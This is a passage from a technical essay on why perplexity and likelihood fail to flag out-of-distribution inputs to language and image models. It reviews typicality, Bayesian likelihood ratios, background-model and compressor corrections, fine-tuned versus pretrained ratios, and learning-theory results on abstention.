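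The sequences with log-likelihoods near the average form the typical set. Formally, a sequence is in the typical set if the average of −log p over its elements is within some small ε of the entropy, which is 0.325 nats per toss for this coin. As the sequence gets longer, the probability that it falls in the typical set approaches 1. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that typicality explains the result with the house numbers.

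Their illustration is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but there is very little volume near the centre, so samples almost always lie about √d standard deviations from it, where d is the number of dimensions. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, that is about 55 standard deviations. If the centre is a plain grey image, the model will practically never generate anything like it, even though no other image has a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers either.

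The coin example is a special case of the entropy argument. Let q be the distribution that always produces 100 heads. Its entropy is zero, and its divergence from the coin's distribution is 10.5 nats. The coin's entropy over 100 tosses is 32.5 nats, so the condition in the last section holds easily.

In prose, the improbable parts are surnames, numbers and changes of subject. A text in which every word was the most probable one would have a higher likelihood than any particular newspaper article of the same length, even though readers could tell that it wasn't a newspaper article.

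A detector could also flag prompts whose likelihood is suspiciously high, which is the idea behind one of the repairs. But whether a sample looks typical depends on what the detector measures. Li and colleagues note that in the Gaussian example, the plain grey image looks atypical if we measure its distance from the centre, but typical if we measure the average of its pixel values, which is close to zero for nearly all samples. In the coin example, ninety heads followed by ten tails has a log-likelihood of exactly −32.5, so a test based on likelihood would pass it, but a test that counted switches between heads and tails would flag it. Which test is better depends on what else might have produced the sequence.

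### The missing alternative

Write p(x) for the probability of a prompt under the training distribution and p(x | OOD) for its probability under whatever other distribution it might have come from. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the prompt is OOD:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

The last factor, the prior odds, is the same for every prompt, so the ranking of prompts depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). The likelihood is only the denominator, and as Li and colleagues say, we generally learn nothing about the ratio from knowing p(x).

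Their example uses single numbers instead of texts. In-distribution numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and out-of-distribution (OOD) numbers come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The numbers −3 and 3 have the same in-distribution density, 0.0044, so a likelihood threshold would flag both or neither, even with a perfect model of that distribution. But the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density is exp(2x − 2), which favours OOD by about 55 to 1 at 3 and in-distribution by about 3,000 to 1 at −3.

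Li and colleagues then vary the model's mean. A mean of 0 matches the training data exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.855 in this example. Detection improves as the mean goes to minus infinity, where the model fits the data arbitrarily badly but the AUROC reaches 0.921, the highest any score can achieve. When the mean is far to the left, the model's density falls steadily from left to right across all the numbers that ever occur, so the largest numbers, which are the most likely to be OOD, get the lowest densities.

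In another of their examples, which is closer to language, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common. An accurate model of the breeds will give each dog breed about a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so every dog will look far more OOD than every cat if judged by likelihood. If the purpose is to detect other animals, the breeds are irrelevant and the model should score only the species. The same problem occurs with sentences. When the same content could be worded in a thousand ways, each wording gets only a small share of the content's probability, whereas a statement with one fixed wording gets all of it.

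The ratio would work well on the news page dated 2031. Suppose that real news pages from 2031 are written like those in the corpus apart from the date, so that every other token has the same probability under both distributions and cancels out. The model gave the date token a surprisal of 9.5 nats. On a real page from 2031, that year would be almost certain, with a surprisal of perhaps 0.1 nats. The log ratio is then 9.4 nats, a ratio of about 12,000 to one, and all of it comes from the date token, which barely affected the average over 200 tokens. But computing the ratio requires already having a distribution for news from 2031.

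This choice of alternative is unavoidable. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. This is plausible because, for any detector score without ties, the OOD distribution could be the training distribution restricted to texts that score below the median. The two distributions differ, but the score's AUROC is 0.25, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

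### Repetition makes any text cheap

The causes so far would apply to any predictor. Language models can also copy from earlier in the prompt, which lowers the perplexity of strange text.

Copying is useful in training because ordinary text repeats itself. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have already appeared in the roughly 4,000 tokens before them. Transformers learn components dedicated to copying, called induction heads. According to *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), the model attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current pattern, then raises that token's score. Olsson and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that it cites, define induction heads by their ability to help a model copy a repeated sequence of random tokens, so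 the sequence evidently does not have to resemble anything in the corpus.

A prompt might consist of k copies of the same 50 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. On the first copy, no predictor can average less than log 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token. If a good copier then averages only 0.1 nats per token on each further copy, the average over all k copies is (10.8 + 0.1 · (k − 1)) / k.

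| Copies | Average loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 230 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

By the fifth copy, the nonsense has a lower perplexity than the news page, whose perplexity was 12.2 with an ordinary date. The 0.1 nats figure is an assumption, and real models may copy less well. Godey and Artzi found that standard Transformers fail at a simple artificial copying task when the vocabulary is large, and they propose an extra output component to improve copying.

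The measured results agree with the direction of the calculation. In the 2021 comparison, repeating a phrase five times lowered perplexity's AUROC to 0.196. The images of one constant colour are a closely similar case because they repeat the same pixel value thousands of times.

The training data do settle that repeated nonsense should continue, so a low perplexity for it is not an error in itself, as with the forty random letters earlier. The low perplexity becomes misleading when the repetition ends, or when the repeated part is what makes the prompt underdetermined. Suppose someone pastes the page from 2031 into an email and the reply quotes it in full. The first copy averages 2.535 nats per token and the second about 0.1, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of 3.7. If the reply asks what happens next on the bus routes, the continuing-world predictor and the fiction predictor still make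 different predictions. Even within a single copy, the year is surprising only once, because the model can copy it from the top of the page if it appears again in a caption or a copyright line.

### A low perplexity on an answer the model gets wrong

The theorem by Veličković and colleagues mentioned earlier, about models that copy strings of zeros and ones, shows that a model can assign the correct answer a low perplexity and still give a different answer. Because the theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct answer, it doesn't describe an unfamiliar prompt getting a low perplexity.

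The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the model is a decoder-only Transformer (the usual type of language model, in which each position can use only the tokens before it), and its position encoding has a technical property called compactness, as most current encodings do. Second, the model always outputs its most probable token. Third, the model correctly copies every initial stretch of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

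Then, for any ε > 0, at every sufficiently large length the model copies some other string wrongly, even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. As γ approaches zero, −log(1 − γ) does too.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, such a Transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. Suppose we flip one bit of a string of length N that the model copies confidently. The changed fraction is 1/N, so if the string is long enough, the model's predictions hardly change and it outputs the original string, which is wrong only at the flipped bit. Numerical safeguards in the software keep the loss at that position finite, and dividing by N makes it negligible.

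For example, suppose the model gives 0.99 to each bit of the original string, and so 0.01 to the flipped bit. The log-perplexity of the correct copy is 0.30 at 16 bits, 0.046 at 128 bits and 0.015 at 1,000 bits. A string with no error would have 0.010, so the mistake is obvious from the score at 16 bits but would be easy to miss at 1,000.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for the experiments with rows of zeros described earlier. Gemma 3 4B's results were noisy partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too soon.

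The assumption about an infinite string is strong, because no real model stays accurate at unlimited length. The theorem also does not specify the length at which the failure begins. One changed token in a 200-token page is 0.5% of the input, and models do respond to changes of that size. For example, stating a different year in the prompt nearly always changed the year that models gave when asked.

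A second experiment in the same paper tests distribution shift directly. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to classify strings of up to 16 bits by whether they have an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of those lengths, copies with lower log-perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

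They attribute this to confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two options. If it is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6, its log-perplexity is 0.59. If it is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, its log-perplexity rises to 0.70, because whenever it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.01. Perplexity depends on both accuracy and confidence, and the two can stop matching off-distribution.

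### Would a perfect model do better?

Because of entropy and typicality, even a perfect model of the training distribution could assign a high likelihood to an unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues dispute that this explains the failures on images, which they attribute to misestimation: the models had learned the training distribution badly. They also criticise the idea that relevant out-of-distribution data lie where the true distribution has a high likelihood.

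CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles but has no category for house numbers. If its underlying distribution gives house numbers zero probability, KL(q‖p) is infinite, the entropy condition fails, and a perfect model would reject every image in SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point, although they favour entropy as the explanation. Since real models give SVHN likelihoods far from zero, they conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem. In that case, the penalty of 0.33 bits estimated above is specific to Glow, and the true distribution could impose a much larger one.

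*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) found that models of Glow's type learn local correlations between pixels, which are much the same in any collection of images, and that changing the architecture can push them towards learning the pictures' content. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a newer diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures it had not trained on, and its loss was a very poor way to detect that they were OOD.

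By contrast, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports success with an outlier test based on the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. Improving a model's fit doesn't reliably improve detection, at least in the range that researchers have tried. When Li and colleagues trained flow models of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images, the worst-fitting models did poorly, but the AUROC eventually fell as the fit kept improving. None of these models was close to perfect, so the result doesn't show how a perfect one would perform.

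The two explanations are less opposed than they look, because a model can be extremely close to perfect by the usual measure and still fail. Let the model be a mixture of the true distribution and a tiny share w of the OOD distribution:

m(x) = (1 − w) · p(x) + w · q(x)

Since m(x) is at least (1 − w) · p(x), the extra loss on training data is at most −log(1 − w), which is about w. Since m(x) is also at least w · q(x), the average loss on OOD data is at most H(q) + log(1/w). With w = 10⁻¹⁰, the extra loss on photographs is at most about one ten-billionth of a nat, too little for any test set to detect. On house numbers, the average loss is at most 23 nats, or 33 bits, per image higher than that of a perfect model of house numbers. The entropy of the house numbers is an estimated 4,300 bits per image lower than that of the photographs, so the house numbers would still get much higher likelihoods.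 The model would generate a house number about once in ten billion samples, which fits the observation that samples never look like SVHN.

Nobody has shown that real models' errors have this form. If they do, Zhang and colleagues are right that misestimation is the cause, and further training on photographs would barely correct it.

### From image densities to probabilities of text

One argument from the image literature applies only weakly to text. An image model usually returns a density, which is probability per unit of volume, and a density depends on how we record the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that this dependence undermines density-based anomaly detection even when the model is exact. Suppose a brightness value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If we store the square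 of the brightness instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), where y is the stored number. A brightness of 0.1 now has ten times the density of a brightness of 1, although the pictures have not changed.

A language model assigns each string of tokens a probability mass, not a density. Renumbering the tokens, or recoding each string as a different one, does not change any of these probabilities. Perplexity divides the total loss by the number of tokens, so it still depends on the encoding, though less than a density does. A text with a total loss of 300 nats has a perplexity of 20.1 if the tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and 12.2 if it splits it into 120.

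The other arguments don't need densities. Bayes' rule is the same for discrete data, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the entropy decomposition is too. The coin example explains typicality by counting sequences, where the Gaussian example uses volume.

The defence that a perfect model would reject OOD data outright is weaker for text than for images. CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of object, whereas a corpus taken from the web contains a little of almost everything, including server logs, price lists and pages of repeated characters. The true distribution is then a mixture like the one above, and a perfect model has to reproduce it. Suppose that one document in a million is a server log. Its rarity adds at most ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats to the loss for the whole document. If the document has 1,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, its average loss is at most 0.514 nats per token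 and its perplexity at most 1.67, compared with 20.1 for ordinary prose. If one document in ten were a server log, the limit would be 1.65, so having a hundred thousand times as much of this text in the corpus would hardly change the score.

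## Correcting the likelihood with a second measurement

A language model can have a low loss on a server log because it was trained on similar logs or because logs are easy to predict, and the loss alone can't distinguish these cases. Three corrections compare the loss with a second measurement: another model's loss on the same input, the input's compressed size, or the usual loss on ordinary text.

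The comparison with a second model has the best theoretical support. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) catches the largest possible share of OOD texts at every false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC. In practice nobody knows either distribution, and the methods below differ mainly in what they substitute for p(x | OOD).

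### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to predict the next letter in 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then used its likelihood to detect fragments from classes discovered after 2016. The AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G's and C's in a fragment, which is a poor guide to whether the fragment comes from a known class.

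Their remedy is a second model that learns such general statistics and little else.

1. Train the main model, p, on the in-distribution data.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the data by replacing each letter, with probability μ, by a different letter chosen at random.
3. Train a background model, b, with the same architecture on the corrupted copy.
4. Score each input by the difference of the two log-likelihoods, and flag high scores (Ren and colleagues use the opposite sign):

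S(x) = log b(x) − log p(x)

Values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked in most of their experiments. They chose μ using OOD examples of a different kind from those in the final test, so tuning the method requires some real or simulated OOD data.

Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background part and a meaningful part, such as stop words and content words in a text. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a more general account, using the decomposition of the loss into entropy and divergence. Averaged over texts from a distribution q, the score is

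[H(q) + KL(q‖p)] − [H(q) + KL(q‖b)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖b)

The entropy of the incoming text drops out, so predictable text no longer gets a discount merely for being predictable.

In the earlier example, the model of prose had an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on prose and 2.0 on server logs. Suppose a background model has a loss of 3.6 on prose and 1.0 on logs. Subtracting its loss from the first model's gives scores of −0.6 for prose and +1.0 for logs, which correctly marks the logs as less familiar. But if the background model predicts logs badly, with a loss of 4.5, the logs score −2.5 and look more familiar than the prose. The order reverses once the background model's loss on logs exceeds 2.6. A background model therefore has to be reasonably good at predicting the unfamiliar text, which is hard to ensure without some idea of what that text will be.

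On images, the ratio almost removed the failures, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. On bacterial DNA, which is closer to text because it is a sequence of discrete symbols, the AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755, but still exceeded the 0.695 of an ensemble of 20 classifiers. Bacterial classes that were genetically further from the training classes were easier to detect.

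### A compressor as the background model

Training a background model takes work, and Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, replace it with an ordinary lossless compressor. If L(x) is the compressed size of the input in bits, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms divided by the number of pixel values. A compressor implicitly gives each input a probability of 2 to the power −L(x), so this is again a likelihood ratio. A positive score means that the compressor describes the input in fewer bits than the model does.

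To show that complexity drives the likelihood, Serrà and colleagues averaged the pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew. Across their image collections, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the AUROCs for two such models before and after the correction.

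| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

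The correction makes the simple images detectable but helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs resemble the training images. Even Glow's AUROCs of 0.736 and 0.716 on these two collections are less impressive than they look. Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with the training images, and the same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for CIFAR-10's own test images, where 0.5 would be ideal.

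They suggest using other lossless compressors for text. This should correct for the low loss on repeated text, because a compressor also needs few extra bits to store a second copy of a passage. But a general-purpose compressor has no built-in information about English. The 200-token news page has a loss of 500 nats under the language model, which is 721 bits or about 90 bytes. A compressor might need 450 bytes for the same page, nearly 3,000 bits more than the model, and it would need more than the model on almost any readable prompt. Changing the year to 2031 adds 7 nats, or 10 bits, to the model's loss and practically nothing to the compressed size, which is a tiny change in a score that also varies with spelling, vocabulary and layout.

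### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test uses no second model. It compares the average loss on new data with the average loss on the training distribution, and flags differences in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 is

T = | (1/M) · Σ [−log p(xₘ)] − Ĥ |

where Ĥ estimates the entropy. They first tried averaging the loss over samples that the model generated, but the average over the training data detected OOD inputs markedly better. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches of size M from held-out data, computed T for each, and took the 99th percentile.

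With the biased coin, T is 22 nats for a run of 100 heads but at most 13.2 for about 97% of ordinary runs, so the test would flag the 100 heads. It would also flag most of the server logs, because the loss on a 100-token log is about 100 nats lower than on prose, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

The test works best on batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A single prompt is a batch of one, although a long prompt provides many tokens to average over.

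Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not for that of the incoming data. OOD text, such as repeated nonsense, can have low entropy and a large divergence that add up to an ordinary loss. Four copies of the same 50 random tokens make a 200-token prompt with an average loss of (10.8 + 0.3)/4 = 2.8 nats, while the ordinary news page averages 2.5. Under the earlier rough model of token surprisals, the averages of 200-token pages have a standard deviation of 0.18 nats. The nonsense is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold at the 99th percentile would not flag it.

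Nalisnick and colleagues found real cases of this kind. A PixelCNN trained on clothing assigned pictures of letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the typicality test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images per batch. Two tests that also used features of the images flagged 99% and 100%. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average loss was closer to Ĥ on CIFAR images than on held-out faces, so no threshold on T could reject the CIFAR images and accept the faces.

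### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained parent

For many language models a trained background model already exists. Developers often take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a narrower collection of text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pretrained parent as the background:

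S(x) = log p_pretrained(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue that using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD text consists of uniformly random strings. Real OOD text is usually human language, and the pretrained model covers much of it. They say that Jin and colleagues had already tried the likelihood ratio with GPT-2 in 2022 and found it inferior to Jin's own method. They set out to show that the ratio does better with larger models.

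They used Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. For most tests they fine-tuned these with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and they used no category labels. In the far-OOD test, the in-distribution data were online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups. With Llama 2 7B, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 against film reviews, news headlines and image captions. The test was easy, however, since an earlier method based on distances in RoBERTa's hidden states had already scored between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same sets.

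Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.008 against the short SST-2 film reviews, but the comparison is unfair to perplexity because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did not divide the log-likelihood by length. They acknowledge that newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews. Length may have helped the likelihood ratio too, which is also a sum not divided by length. If fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.1 nats per token on all text, a 300-token post would score −30 and a 20-token review −2, and the review would look OOD only because it is short. Length can hardly explain the ratio's AUROC of 1.000 on IMDB reviews, which are long.

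The near-OOD test is more informative. It uses short requests to digital assistants, and the OOD requests are of kinds that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran the competing methods on the same data splits.

| Method | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Ratio, Llama 2 7B | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Ratio, Llama 2 13B | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
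| Ratio of two small recurrent networks (2020) | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Contrastive learning (2022) | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Distance in hidden states, using category labels (2021) | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The ratio beat the other methods that used no labels, and moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference. On CLINC150, which has 150 in-distribution categories, the method that used labels did much better.

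The ratio can do worse than likelihood alone when the background model is a poor stand-in for the OOD text, as a test on spam shows. With Llama 2 7B fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio had a higher AUROC than likelihood on Enron emails (0.991 against 0.721) but a lower one on text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower score to deliberate misspellings, which make the spam unlike ordinary language. When they also fine-tuned the background model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000.

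The experiment closest to screening prompts used versions of Llama 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. The OOD questions came from general question sets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). Zhang, Xiao and colleagues scored the question itself. They also had the fine-tuned model write an answer, and computed the ratio for the answer alone and for the answer given the question. The table shows AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter models, with school mathematics problems from GSM8K as the in-distribution data for the mathematics model.

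| Specialist model | OOD questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.716 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.994 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.352 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.247 |

The answer-alone ratio does best only for the law model, although Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. Scoring the question works best for medicine, but for mathematics it ranks almost every BoolQ question as more in-distribution than the mathematics problems, giving an AUROC of 0.054. They attribute this to the shortness of the questions, but a lack of information would push the AUROC towards 0.5. Anyone using the method on prompts would need OOD examples to find out which ratio to trust.

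*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) objects that such ratios take too much computation and assume that the pretrained model covers all anomalies. The paper does not test either objection, because it leaves the ratio out of its comparison. The text-message result supports the objection about coverage. Whether the ratio takes too much computation depends on the use, since it needs one run of each model per prompt.

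### No broader model behind the pretrained one

The ratio measures how far a prompt is from the fine-tuning data, using the pretrained model to represent text in general. A contract would score as OOD for a model fine-tuned on recipes, even if the pretrained model predicts contracts very well. But for a model fine-tuned on news, the ratio would probably not flag the page dated 2031, because its layout and vocabulary resemble the fine-tuning data and both models learned about dates from the same corpus.

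Screening prompts for the pretrained model itself would require a background model that covers text missing from its corpus. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests this situation without a background model, using a small Pythia model and treating its training corpus, the Pile, as in-distribution. Perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on Twitter posts, 0.65 on 4chan posts and 0.48 on a collection of reports. Its mean over five collections was 0.78. The competing methods measured distances in hidden states. One could apply a ratio there too, as relative Mahalanobis distance does, but it would still need a background.

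Several candidates are available. What each would measure follows from the formula for the score, though the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

A uniform distribution over tokens adds the same constant for every token. After division by length, the ratio ranks prompts exactly as perplexity does.

Subtracting the surprisal under a unigram model, which depends only on how common each token is, makes a token's score the negative of its pointwise mutual information with the context. "Salt" and "coriander" both score −7.6 nats in the soup sentence, so the recipe with uncommon spices no longer raises a false alarm. But the correction also removes nearly all of the difference between the dates "2024" and "2031". Suppose "2024" makes up one token in 10,000 and "2031" one in 10 million, which gives unigram surprisals of 9.2 and 16.1 nats. The model's own surprisals were 2.5 and 9.5,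 so the two dates score −6.7 and −6.6. An n-gram model with a longer history would also correct for stock phrases, and the ratio would then mostly measure how much distant context improves the model's predictions.

Comparing the larger model with a smaller one trained on the same corpus cancels what both have learned, so the log-likelihood ratio measures what the extra size adds. The ratio is close to zero when both models predict a text well and also when both predict it badly. When the larger model assigns a higher likelihood, the reason may be memorisation, as with the price of the pewter jug. The year 2031 has high surprisal under both models because neither was trained on news from after 2024, so most of that surprisal cancels.

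| Background model | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over tokens | Nothing, once divided by length | Perplexity |
| Unigram or n-gram | Word frequency, stock phrases | The benefit of longer context |
| Compressor | Repetition within the prompt | Most of the model's knowledge of language |
| Smaller model, same corpus | What both models learned | The benefit of size, including memorisation |

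None of these provides a model of 2031 news, which would reveal the prompt's date, and the corpus contains no pages from 2031 to train such a model on.

A second measurement can also come from the same model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adjusts the loss by the entropy of the model's own predictions to judge whether a text was in the training corpus. A simple version takes each token's surprisal and subtracts the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position, which is the expected surprisal under that distribution. Suppose this entropy is 2.5 nats where the page gives its year and 8 nats where it gives a surname. If "2031" and the surname both have a surprisal of 9.5 nats, the year exceeds its expected value by 7 nats and the surname by only 1.5. This separates the date from the surnames that hid it in the window scores,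 if the detector uses the largest excess rather than the average. But a misprint in the middle of the Apache licence would have just as large an excess, even though the training data determine what comes next there.

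## What can be proved about abstaining when hypotheses disagree

The corrected likelihoods all measure how surprising a prompt is. The definition of an underdetermined prompt suggests a more direct detector, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data, answers when they all agree, and abstains when they differ. Nobody can run this detector in this exact form on a language model, but learning theorists have proved results about it and several related detectors, each under its own assumptions.

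### Ruling out hypotheses one at a time

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study a learner that may abstain but fails the whole run if it gives a single wrong answer. The learner has a class H of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner either answers or abstains. It sees the correct answer only after abstaining. The aim is to limit the number of abstentions.

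When H is finite and the feedback has no noise, their enumeration algorithm is the detector described above.

1. Start with all the hypotheses in H.
2. For each input, compute the answer of every remaining hypothesis.
3. If the answers are all the same, return that answer.
4. Otherwise abstain, observe the correct answer, and delete every hypothesis that gave a different one.

The algorithm never deletes the true hypothesis, so any answer on which the remaining hypotheses agree is correct. After each abstention, it deletes at least one hypothesis, because two that disagree can't both be right. The learner never abstains once only one hypothesis is left, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times, whatever the adversary asks.

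For example, suppose a learner has to choose between "a" and "an" and considers four rules. Each rule puts "an" before certain words and "a" before the rest:

- Rule A: words that begin with a vowel letter
- Rule B: words that begin with a vowel sound (the truth)
- Rule C: words that begin with a vowel letter or an h
- Rule D: words that begin with a vowel sound or an h

| Next word | A | B | C | D | Learner | Rules left |
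|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | an | an | an | an | Answers "an" | A, B, C, D |
| hour | a | an | an | an | Abstains, then sees "an" | B, C, D |
| honest | – | an | an | an | Answers "an" | B, C, D |
| university | – | a | an | a | Abstains, then sees "a" | B, D |
| hotel | – | a | – | an | Abstains, then sees "a" | B |
| one-way | – | a | – | – | Answers "a" | B |

The learner abstains three times, the most that four rules allow. If "hotel" had come before "university", it would have eliminated C and D together, and the learner would have abstained only twice. The learner gets "honest" right while three rules remain, so it can answer safely before identifying the true rule.

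The bound is small only when the hypothesis class is small. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to abstain at most 89 times while learning to predict which groups will fight. An owner who only memorised outcomes might abstain once for each of the 1,024 possible groups.

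Never being wrong can also require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose the truth is a conjunction over n possible features, such as "yes if features 1, 3 and 7 are all present". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that has to abstain when unsure may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million abstentions.

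Text also violates the assumption of noiseless feedback. After an abstention, the learner would see one continuation, not the distribution it came from, and a hypothesis that gave the observed word a probability of 0.2 may still be correct. Li, Littman and Walsh show that learning a single probability to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) abstentions. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 738, all on the same input. They also give a method for choosing among k noisy hypotheses, which tracks each hypothesis's squared error on inputs where the hypotheses disagree, but the number of abstentions grows roughly as k log k / ε².

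### Learning from in-distribution data alone

The learner above receives the correct answer whenever it abstains, but a detector built from a training corpus usually has no OOD examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when such a detector can succeed. They call detection learnable if, as the in-distribution sample grows, some algorithm approaches the lowest loss available in its class of classifiers, at a rate that holds for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration.

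If the allowed pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions include every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any class that contains more than one way of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged. This is because the two distributions can overlap, and in the extreme case both consist of the same single prompt. Suppose a share s of the test inputs is OOD. Accepting the prompt then has a loss of s and flagging it has a loss of 1 − s, so the best choice has a loss of min(s, 1 − s). The algorithm sees only in-distribution data, which contain no information about s. If it accepts the prompt with probability r, its excess loss is 1 − r when s is zero and approaches r as s approaches one. These two values add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more, however large the sample.

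Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which holds even without overlap. It applies to classes of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning. Detection is still not learnable, however, if for each input some classifier in the class would flag it, and if there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier in the class can accept. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

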